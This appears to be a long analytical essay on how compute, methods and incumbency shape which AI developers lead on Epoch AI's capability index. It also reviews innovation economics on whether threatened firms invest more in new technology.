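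### How fast methods improve

The value a = 3 comes from several estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate works out to 2.8x a year, with a confidence interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found about 3x, by measuring how quickly the price of a given benchmark performance fell among open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This method tracks the cost of running models rather than training them, so the close agreement may be partly luck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both estimates with a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

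Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the statistical method behind the ECI, found faster progress than earlier work but described its results as broadly consistent with that work. The best guess in the later Epoch AI essay was 10x, but it was very uncertain.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, which estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls 60-fold each year. For each of several capability levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the rates across levels, and the weights are subjective.

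This estimate partly suits the formula, because a rival is also trying to reach a level that another developer has already reached. But the biggest savings come from small models that reproduce old capabilities, and a developer two months behind the frontier can't wait for those, so I'd be surprised if 60x applied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The lead depends only weakly on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Raising that estimate twentyfold, from 3x to 60x, only shortens the lead that a 2x compute advantage gives from 3.3 months to 1.5.

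More data of the same kind may not be enough to determine the rate. Epoch AI points out that developers improved their methods and scaled up their compute at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. The past rate may also be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of the research.

### If the ratio changes

The formula gives the lead at one moment. Calculating when a rival will reach the leader's current level requires only the rival's growth rate, but the lead will be the same next year only if the ratio is unchanged.

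Compute ratios between developers changed a lot in 2025. Applied to Epoch AI's compute estimates, the formula implies that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from 2.9 months to 1.8 during the year, while its lead over SpaceXAI grew from about 3 months to 5.

Anthropic has kept growing faster than OpenAI since then. Its spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If compute followed spending exactly, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's would fall from 1.46 by a quarter each year, and the two would be equal in the spring of 2027. This date is very rough because the companies pay different prices for their chips, but a constant ratio is clearly a bad assumption for a race that lasts several years.

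### If developers keep their methods secret

The assumption that all developers use the same methods matters more. If one developer's methods are more efficient, k has to be multiplied by the ratio of the developers' efficiencies. Anthropic could have cancelled OpenAI's whole compute advantage at the end of 2025 with methods that were 1.46 times as efficient.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure such differences. They compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the remaining variation in scores came from the release date, which reflects progress shared across developers, and how much came from the developer.

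Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, which is somewhat over threefold a year and fits a = 3. On a mathematics benchmark, they improved 11-fold. However, almost all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second of the study's three periods, and none came between the second and third, so the yearly rate doesn't look steady.

Efficiency varied widely between developers. Microsoft, which mostly made small models, was about 60 times as efficient as the small developers that served as the baseline, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. The study's coefficients imply that OpenAI's methods were only about 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic's, which would add roughly a month to OpenAI's lead. But the standard errors are so large that Anthropic's methods could easily have been more efficient, and the training compute figures for both companies' models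 are outside estimates.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which suggests that secret methods matter less there. I think this overstates the importance of compute. The best early model in their comparison was Meta's Llama 2-70B, which has an ECI of 114 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-4 came out four months earlier and has an ECI of 126. Starting from a model so far below the actual frontier exaggerates the growth in compute, and probably also the share of performance attributed to it.

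The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were the largest change in methods of the period. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with much less compute, followed in January 2025 with R1, which scored higher than OpenAI's first preview. OpenAI therefore had a major new method to itself for about four months, longer than the lead its compute gave it over Anthropic a year later. A developer that makes such a discovery and keeps it secret for a few months can gain more than it would from doubling its compute.

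Even models from the same developer vary widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between a developer's models near the top of the distribution and those near the bottom. At 12x growth a year, that is a year and a half of progress. Some of these models are specialised or only lightly adapted from others, so the spread among flagship models is surely smaller. But a flagship half as efficient as expected would still set its developer back more than three months.

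### Which compute counts

The formula also assumes that developers put the same share of their compute into research. Suppose Anthropic had put 73% of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents into research at the end of 2025, while OpenAI put in 50% of its 1.74 million. Each would have had about 870,000 for research, so OpenAI would have had no lead in research compute. Anthropic's prospectus suggests its actual share was between 52% and 66%, which would make OpenAI's research lead worth two to seven weeks.

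One developer can have the largest total fleet, another the largest research budget and a third the largest training run, because the three depend on different decisions. The fleet depends on how much money a developer can raise and how many customers it expects. The research budget is the compute left over after serving those customers. The largest training run depends on how much of that budget the developer is willing to risk on a single model, and on how many chips it can connect.

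At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had the largest fleet and Google DeepMind may have had the largest research budget, but SpaceXAI could still have done the largest training run. If OpenAI put a tenth of its research compute into one model, roughly the share it used for its final runs in 2024, that model would get about 87,000 H100-equivalents. If SpaceXAI used half of its compute for research and a third of that for one model, that model would get about 100,000. The SpaceXAI fractions are invented but not extreme, and most of the company's chips were already in two data centres near each other.

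The largest run doesn't necessarily produce the best model, though. GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but scored 150 on the ECI to GPT-4.5's 138. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about twice as much compute as GPT-4, in what was then one of the largest known runs. It scored 129, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier.

The research budget is probably the best of the three to use in the formula. Developers use it to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and they can always choose to put more of it into one large run.

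### A check against model scores

Converting the gap between two models' ECI scores into time gives a rough check on the formula. One Epoch AI analysis finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Another finds a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. One point therefore corresponds to between three and a half and four weeks at the recent rates, compared with about six weeks at the earlier rate.

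The formula puts OpenAI 1.8 months, or about two points, ahead of Anthropic at the end of 2025. The table compares the two companies' best released models on four dates, each just after one or both companies had released a new model.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Anthropic's best model | Leader and lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | OpenAI, 4.1–4.4 months |
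| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.0 | OpenAI, about 1 month |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Anthropic, under 3 weeks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | OpenAI, 1.6–1.7 months |

On average, OpenAI was ahead by about a month and a half, which is close to the formula's prediction. But the ECI isn't precise enough to confirm a lead this short. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two leading models in June extend about three points, or two and a half months, either way. Scores also shift when Epoch AI refits the index to new results. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 points in the data behind the first three rows and 162 in Epoch AI's September announcement, a difference equal to half the lead the formula predicts.

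The answer also depends on the skill being measured. In September, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra at 164. If software scores rise at about the same rate as the general index, that three-point lead put Anthropic two and a half months ahead in software engineering, though OpenAI was ahead overall.

The formula is less accurate for some other developers. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's best model, Grok 4, was 8 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. That is a lag of about seven months, while the formula gives five. Meta's best model, Llama 4 Maverick, was 22 points behind, or about a year and a half, and Meta's smaller supply of compute accounts for less than three months of that lag.

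## Have the developers with the most compute built the best models?

The developers with the most compute have broadly built the best models, but with large exceptions. OpenAI probably used the most compute at the end of 2025, and it held the record on the ECI for over three quarters of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. But Anthropic took the record from OpenAI in 2024 and again in 2026, both times with less compute. Google DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI but seldom held the record. As of September 2026, Meta and SpaceXAI had never held it.

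### Who has held the record

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, at 98 days.

In many of these changes, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. The record passed from one developer to another only nine times. The table shows how many days each developer held the record between February 29, 2024 and June 30, 2026, based on release dates and the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

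| Developer | Record-setting models | Days with the record | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 662 | 78% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 145 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 45 | 5% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Another edition of the scores has GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June, and on those figures OpenAI's share is 80%.

Anthropic did better in the second half of 2026. It held the record from June 9 until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By then, the share of days since February 2024 on which OpenAI had held the record had fallen to 72%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of global trends. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it. Globaia counts 12 times that the record has passed from one developer to another since GPT-4, though Epoch AI occasionally refits the index, which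 can add or remove one.

Some of these leads are too small to mean anything. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new record. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, though the 90% intervals for the two models were about 7 and 9 points wide. The order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro changes between editions of the scores. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the record by 161 points to 160, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points in one edition and behind by 0.8 in September's.

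When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. At that rate, a lead of 0.8 points corresponds to a time horizon about 11% longer.

Release dates distort the count too. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for the 22 days before that release. If OpenAI had released o3 in December, and the model was already as good then as it was in April, Google would not have held the record that spring.

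Compute also helped OpenAI directly. Five of its twelve record-setting models were "pro" versions, which use more inference compute on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's ordinary models would have held the record on the same days, but on two occasions their lead over a rival would have been less than a third of a point.

### Compute and results side by side

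The table sets Epoch AI's median estimates of compute for December 2025 beside each developer's best released model then and seven months later.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Best model, end of 2025 | Best model, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 |
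| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.1, 154.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.5, 153.9 |

At the end of 2025 the two rankings were almost the same, with only Meta and SpaceXAI out of order. If compute had nothing to do with the quality of models, the rankings would match at least this well about one time in 24. By July 2026 the match was looser, because Anthropic had gone from third to first. Chance would produce a match at least that good about one time in nine. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI were then within a point of each other, so their order means little.

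The biggest exception is the Chinese developer Moonshot, which is not in the table. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, higher than any model from DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. All Chinese companies together owned only about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Moonshot very probably had far less compute than any of the five. Kimi K3's score may somewhat overstate its ability, because Moonshot has usually published its models for anyone to download, and Epoch AI has some evidence that developers who do this tune their models harder for benchmarks. But the extra tuning would have to account for about 3 points of the score to bring Kimi K3 down to the level of DeepMind's best model.

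### How each developer got there

GPT-4's long lead is the best early evidence that more compute produces better models. Meta took 16 months to release a higher-scoring model, Llama 3.1-405B, which used about twice as much training compute. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* pointed out that the chart of leads since then can support two readings: that GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out, and that competition has become much fiercer, with new leaders arriving sooner and improving on the old ones by less.

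But Google almost certainly had more chips than OpenAI at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents then, and Google had been designing its own AI chips for years. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a mid-sized model released that December, still scored 9 points below GPT-4. OpenAI's advantage came at least partly from putting a lot of compute into one large language model before its competitors did.

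Since then, DeepMind's position has risen and fallen much faster than its compute could have. In February 2025, its best model was about 6 points behind OpenAI's. DeepMind took the record in March, lost it in April, and regained it in November with Gemini 3 Pro, by almost 3 points. By July 2026, it was 8 points behind Anthropic. DeepMind had roughly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of both 2024 and 2025, so compute can't explain much of this.

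Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. It still held the record for 124 days in 2024, 84 of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 its results were closer to what one would expect from its compute. On the days of its five main releases that year, Anthropic was between 0.3 and 4 points behind OpenAI's best model. The average gap was 2.3 points, or about two months of progress. Its smaller supply of compute implied a lag of two to three months. The comparison slightly favours Anthropic, since its models were new on those days and OpenAI's were not.

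Anthropic's lead in 2026 is harder to explain by compute. Anthropic reportedly spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole year. The company was gaining on OpenAI in compute, but Anthropic very probably still had less when it built Claude Fable 5.

SpaceXAI came closest to the record in July 2025, when it was still called xAI. Its Grok 4 scored 0.6 points less than OpenAI's o3-pro, well within the margin of error. Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 3 points more than Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. Both figures are speculative, but if they are roughly right, xAI used over seven times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI did on GPT-5.

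SpaceXAI then fell behind, and in July 2026 Grok 4.5 was over 8 points short of the record. This fits the compute estimates, because OpenAI's advantage over SpaceXAI grew from 1.9x to 2.8x during 2025. A very large training run let SpaceXAI nearly catch up for a few weeks, and its smaller total compute supply may explain why it couldn't keep up.

Meta is the clearest case of a company that owned many chips and got little from them. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was almost 12 points behind the record. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-5, so Meta's best model of the year used very little of the company's compute. Maverick's low training compute wasn't the only problem. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released at the same time, used nearly twice as much training compute and scored 2.5 points less. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek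 had released an updated version of its V3 model, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 4 points more than Maverick.

Meta changed its approach later that year. The first model to result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was 6 points behind the record, half the gap of a year earlier. By then Meta had hired new researchers and given its AI lab more chips, so the improvement is evidence that both help.

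### A test on 809 models

Five developers are too few to separate the effect of compute from everything else that differs between them. Mertens and colleagues had 809 models, most of them from the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public table of test results for models that anyone can download. They used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others fixed:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

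The score is the share of MMLU-Pro questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing. Its log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, a scale that accounts for improvement being harder at 90% than at 50%. The period term captures progress shared by all developers. The developer term captures differences in how much companies get from the same compute, for example because of better training data, fine-tuning or engineering. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

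The 0.79 means ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

Differences in compute account for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Differences between developers account for 14%, shared progress for about 7%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. For the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute accounts for 45%. Mertens and colleagues summarise the developer effect as 14–18%, but it is larger among models closer in size. It reaches 34% in one of the samples that contain only major developers' larger models or only their smaller ones.

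The claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from a comparison of only two models. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in their earliest period, Meta's Llama 2-70B, and the best in their latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of Llama 2-70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, compute accounts for an increase of 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, while GPT-4.5's less efficient use of compute, compared with OpenAI's other models, lowers the total by 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

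The result holds under several changes of method. Mertens and colleagues tried shorter time periods and different curves for the scores, and the breakdown hardly changed. They also repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, on which compute explains about three quarters of frontier performance. The spread in efficiency among a single developer's models is wider on that test, at 186-fold compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because some developers trained particular models to be good at mathematics.

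### How reliable are the compute figures?

The weakest part of the study is its training compute figures for the top models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure for GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues rely on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is almost certainly too high. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Even if it had run all of them at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, using that much compute would have taken more than nine months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it had far fewer chips for most of 2024. In November 2026, Globaia was still waiting for the first publicly announced training run above 10^27 FLOP.

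Correcting the estimate would not overturn the finding, though. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the 2.5 rise. GPT-4.5 would also no longer look so oddly inefficient next to OpenAI's other models.

Because outside estimates are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model in the latest period. But their figure for its compute, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is nearly 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for the updated version of the same model, probably because they multiply the model's size by the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters to process each word, so multiplying by its full size greatly overstates the compute used.

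With Epoch AI's figure, DeepSeek-V3 used about 4 times as much compute as Llama 2-70B, instead of about 80 times. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the improvement between them in the regression. This calculation is rough because correcting the data would also change the 0.79. Epoch AI's figure also suggests that the study's estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency is much too low.

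How much of the progress at the frontier came from compute depends heavily on which model represents the frontier. GPT-4.5, the larger model, clearly beat DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU-Pro, scoring 85% to V3's 73%. But on the ECI, which combines many tests, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and DeepSeek's updated V3 scored 137.1 a month later.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because nobody had good data on the compute they use while answering. When they added ten of them as a check, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

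### Why close rivals finish out of order

Even if the study's figures are right, they are much more useful for explaining why the models of 2025 beat those of 2023 than for predicting which of two similar companies will be ahead. In the study's sample, a model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, whereas OpenAI had only 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Similarly, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professional is the best.

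The regression implies that the difference between close rivals should be small. With 1.46 times as much training compute and the same methods, a model that scored 84.6%, as GPT-4.5 did, would have scored 86.2%. The effect of compute is weaker among the larger models from major developers, and the gain there would be only about 1 percentage point. The gap between an efficient model and an inefficient one from the same developer is about ten times as large, measured in log-odds.

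Large differences in compute are much harder to overcome. The model in this example would have scored 81% with half as much compute and 53% with a hundredth as much. A developer with half the compute could catch up through one good idea or an unusually successful training run, but a developer with a hundredth would need methods a hundred times as efficient.

Compute can account for much of the progress at the frontier and still be a poor guide to which developer is first. A developer needs a lot of compute to set a record, and the three that have done so since 2023 are among the five with the most compute in the world. The largest advantage among those five was 2.8x, which is small enough for other differences to outweigh. Judging by Kimi K3, a developer can get within about 5 points of the record with much less compute.

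### Methods, focus and people

The developer term in the regression shows that some companies get more from their compute, but not why. The clearest cause in the ECI record is a new method. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. One of them, o1-mini, was a small model, yet it raised the record by 6.6 points, the largest jump in Epoch AI's list up to June 2026. OpenAI then held the record for more than six months.

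Other developers soon adopted the method, and it sped up progress across the field. Since September 2024, the best index score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that faster progress on the index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company that had kept building ever larger models without reasoning would have fallen further behind each year, however much compute it had.

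A developer can also lead by concentrating on one kind of work. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* said Anthropic had taken control of the AI story by the spring of 2026, after its coding tool became popular and it overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses. But OpenAI held the ECI record throughout that spring. The index rewards ability across many tests, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field. Anthropic had put its effort into software, and customers who wanted help with software had reason to think it was ahead.

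Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that something other than larger training runs sped up its progress. METR studied the company from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. According to Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that by October 2026 most of the speedup came from AI systems helping with the research. The speedup began shortly before Anthropic moved from third place to first. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

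It is less clear how much individual researchers matter. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, evidently thought they mattered a lot, since he offered some of them very large pay packages in 2025. He also promised that Meta's new lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". Good researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, which is how they find better methods. Some of the advantage that a developer seems to get from talent or methods is therefore an indirect effect of having had enough chips.

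## Does a firm whose business is threatened invest more in the new technology?

Compute explains only part of why one developer gets ahead of another, and a threatened company with less of it might compensate by trying harder. A threat usually makes an established firm invest more than it otherwise would. But the firm may still invest less than a newcomer with no old business to protect, and it may spend the money on much the same things as before.

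### Why a secure firm holds back

Economists call a firm that already sells in a market an incumbent, and one that might join the market an entrant. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow asked how much a monopolist would gain by inventing a cheaper way to make its own product. If its profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, it gains only P′ − P, because the new profit replaces the old one.

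Arrow compared this with an independent inventor who licenses the same method to an industry of competing firms. The inventor has no old profit to lose, and if the method saves enough money, the royalties can equal P′. If it saves less, the royalties are lower than P′, but Arrow proved that they are always more than the monopolist would gain.

Later economists named this the replacement effect, and it applies to better products as well as cheaper ones. Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* explains that most customers will switch to an improved version of a product, so the firm that sells the old version has less to gain from the new one. Large firms also have more reason to look for cheaper ways to produce, Clancy writes, because they can spread the cost of the research over more sales. If two AI companies differ only in that one has a billion users and the other a million, the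 first saves a thousand times as much by making each answer cheaper. A large incumbent might therefore work on making AI cheaper to run, while a small entrant would work on making it more capable.

Arrow deliberately left out threats to the monopolist by assuming that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which new firms can challenge with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. Frontier AI is closer to competition by that standard, since the ECI record keeps passing from one developer to another.

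### How a rival changes the sums

Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year now. It would earn 14 if it alone had a new technology, and 4 if an entrant got the technology instead. The entrant would then earn 5, because the incumbent would still be selling the old product.

| What the incumbent expects | Its profit if it innovates | Its profit if it doesn't | Its gain | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
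| No rival in sight | 14 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| A rival will otherwise succeed | 14 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

An incumbent that expects no rival to succeed gains less from innovating than the entrant does. If it is sure a rival will succeed, it gains twice as much as the entrant, even though the technology is no better. If it thinks a rival will succeed with probability p, its expected gain from innovating is 4 + 6p, which is more than the entrant's 5 when p is above 1/6.

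This stronger motive is the pre-emption effect, which Gilbert and Newbery set out in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). As Reinganum summarises it in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), the incumbent has more to gain from extra research, so it patents the technology first and keeps its monopoly. In the example, the incumbent gains 14 − 4 = 10 and the entrant gains 5. The incumbent gains more because a monopolist's profit (14) is greater than the two competitors' combined profit (4 + 5). This is usually the case, since competitors push each other's prices down.

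Norbäck and colleagues (2020) point out that in Gilbert and Newbery's analysis an incumbent may develop a "sleeping patent", which it never uses, just to keep competitors out. If the new technology were no more profitable than the old one, the incumbent would still gain 6 by owning it, because it would go on earning 10 instead of 4, while the entrant would gain only 5. A threatened AI company could likewise win the research race and then hold the system back. It would not have reached transformative AI under the rough definition, which requires the world to change.

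Arrow's ranking can also fail when the incumbent faces no threat. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses a new product that only partly substitutes for the old one, in a market where customers differ in taste. A monopolist that sells both products has a stronger incentive to innovate than an entrant that competes with the old one, but only if the new product is better. In the example, this would happen if competition from the old product cut the entrant's profit from 5 to 3, which is less than the 4 a secure incumbent gains.

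In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that the incumbent loses its special motive to pre-empt if firms can sell their patents. An entrant that won could sell the patent to the incumbent, for whom it is worth 10. If the entrant could get nearly that price, it would have nearly as much reason to win as the incumbent.

A more serious problem for AI is that being first hasn't kept rivals out for long, as OpenAI found with reasoning models. Suppose the rival will get the technology whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent would earn 6 with the technology and 4 without it. The incumbent then gains only 2 by innovating, and it can get most of that by adopting the technology a little later. A threatened developer in this position has a reason to keep up, but much less reason to be first.

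### If the winner takes everything

The incumbent's extra motive disappears if the new technology is so good that nobody wants the old product. The incumbent would then earn nothing if the entrant won, and the entrant would earn 14 instead of 5. Each would gain 14 by winning, so the incumbent would have no more reason to invest than the entrant, even though its business is in more danger than before.

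Gilbert and Newbery assumed that research spending determines who wins. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) considered what would happen if success depended partly on luck. According to Reinganum's 1984 reply, the incumbent then invests less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half of the time.

This is because the incumbent still earns an income during the race. If it finishes a year earlier, it earns 14 that year instead of 10, a gain of 4. An entrant that finishes a year earlier earns 14 instead of nothing. The entrant therefore has a stronger incentive to speed up, even though both firms have the same incentive to beat each other.

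How much this matters depends on how long the incumbent expects its old profits to last. Suppose the winner will earn 14 a year for 20 years, or 280 ignoring interest. If the incumbent expects somebody to finish in two years anyway, winning today means giving up two years of old profits, or 20, which is 7% of the prize. If it expects nobody to finish for ten years, it gives up 100, or 36%. The incumbent therefore has almost as much reason to hurry as the entrant if it sees the threat as close, but much less if it sees the threat as distant.

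Both theories simplify the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that when spending determines the outcome, a leader with a tiny advantage can keep its rival out and still behave like a monopolist. In many models where luck matters, past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead and all firms compete hard until the end.

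AI development is somewhere in between. Developers keep their chips and much of what they learn from one model to the next, so a lead can build up. But a single training run can turn out much better or worse than expected. When OpenAI had more compute, Anthropic signed huge contracts for more of its own rather than giving up, which suggests that a tiny advantage isn't enough to discourage rivals.

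### Would the first transformative AI take everything?

A winner-takes-all race is most plausible if takeoff is fast. If a developer's AI could do most paid work more cheaply than people can, the developer could enter almost any industry. If the AI also improved its own software faster than rivals could copy the improvements, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Each competitor would then be competing for roughly the same prize, whether or not it had an old business to lose.

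The near-ties between developers so far suggest a more divided market, in which customers can buy from more than one developer. An incumbent can also own part of its rival, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic. If the incumbent in the example owned 20% of the entrant, it would still receive 2.8 of the entrant's 14 if it lost, so it would gain 11.2 by winning instead of 14. It would still be threatened, but it would have a weaker incentive to win.

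The replacement effect is also weaker when the invention is very valuable. Arrow proved that the incentive to invent is always larger under competition than under monopoly, but that the ratio between the two incentives falls as the invention gets bigger. If an invention is worth 20, a monopolist that already earns 10 gains only 10 from it, while an outside inventor gains 20. If the invention is worth 1,000, the monopolist gains 990 and the outsider 1,000, a difference of only 1%. Transformative AI would probably be worth far more than any company's present profits, so those profits are a weak reason for a company to hold back if it believes it can build the technology.

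But companies have to decide how much to invest in the next model long before they reach transformative AI. A chatbot that answers questions without showing advertisements might earn only slightly more than the search engine it replaces. At that stage the replacement effect can still be large, and a company that repeatedly holds back on small steps may fall too far behind to take the final one. The theory therefore implies that an incumbent has more reason to be slow if it expects gradual progress than if it expects a sudden jump.

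The gains from innovating also change if the incumbent will lose its present profits whatever it does. Suppose AI systems already on sale are going to destroy its old business. Its profit without the new technology falls to zero, and an entrant no longer has to compete with the old product. Either firm would then gain 14 from being the only one with the technology. The incumbent stood to gain only 4 when it thought its business was safe, so it now has much more reason to innovate, but no more than an entrant has.

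A threatened firm may also have less money to invest, because an incumbent's old business often pays for its research. If the firm waits until its profits fall, it will be least able to afford the investment when it most wants to make it. A firm that foresees the threat while it is still profitable has both a reason to invest and the money to do so. Investment may therefore depend more on how early managers recognise a threat than on how serious the threat is.

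### Hard-disk makers

The phrase "innovator's dilemma" comes from a 1997 book by Clayton Christensen, who studied well-run firms that lost their markets to newcomers. One of his main examples was the hard-disk industry. According to his earlier history, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), entrants used new drive designs in new market segments. The new drives improved quickly, and the entrants eventually took over the established markets too. More specialised companies replaced most of the integrated firms that had founded the industry.

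These firms might have been slow because new drives would take sales from their old ones (the replacement effect, also called cannibalisation). They might have had too little reason to pre-empt their rivals. Or innovation might have cost them more than it cost entrants. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to separate these explanations using records of hard-disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998.

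All three forces act on the same decision, so comparing how quickly incumbents and entrants innovated would not have shown the effect of each force. Igami instead estimated a model of an industry with a few large firms, in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A model like this can be used to estimate how firms would have behaved without one of the forces.

Igami found that incumbents had strong motives to pre-empt and could innovate at substantially lower cost than entrants. They still innovated more slowly, and cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups. For example, if 40% of entrants and 10% of incumbents had adopted a new design, cannibalisation would explain at least 17 of the 30 percentage points between them. In a 2013 draft the figure was at least 51%, so the changes Igami made before publication didn't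 affect the result much.

The finding about costs matters most for AI because a developer with a lot of compute, like the incumbents in the hard-disk industry, can try out ideas more cheaply than its rivals. Even with that advantage and the threat from entrants, the incumbents weren't faster than the entrants.

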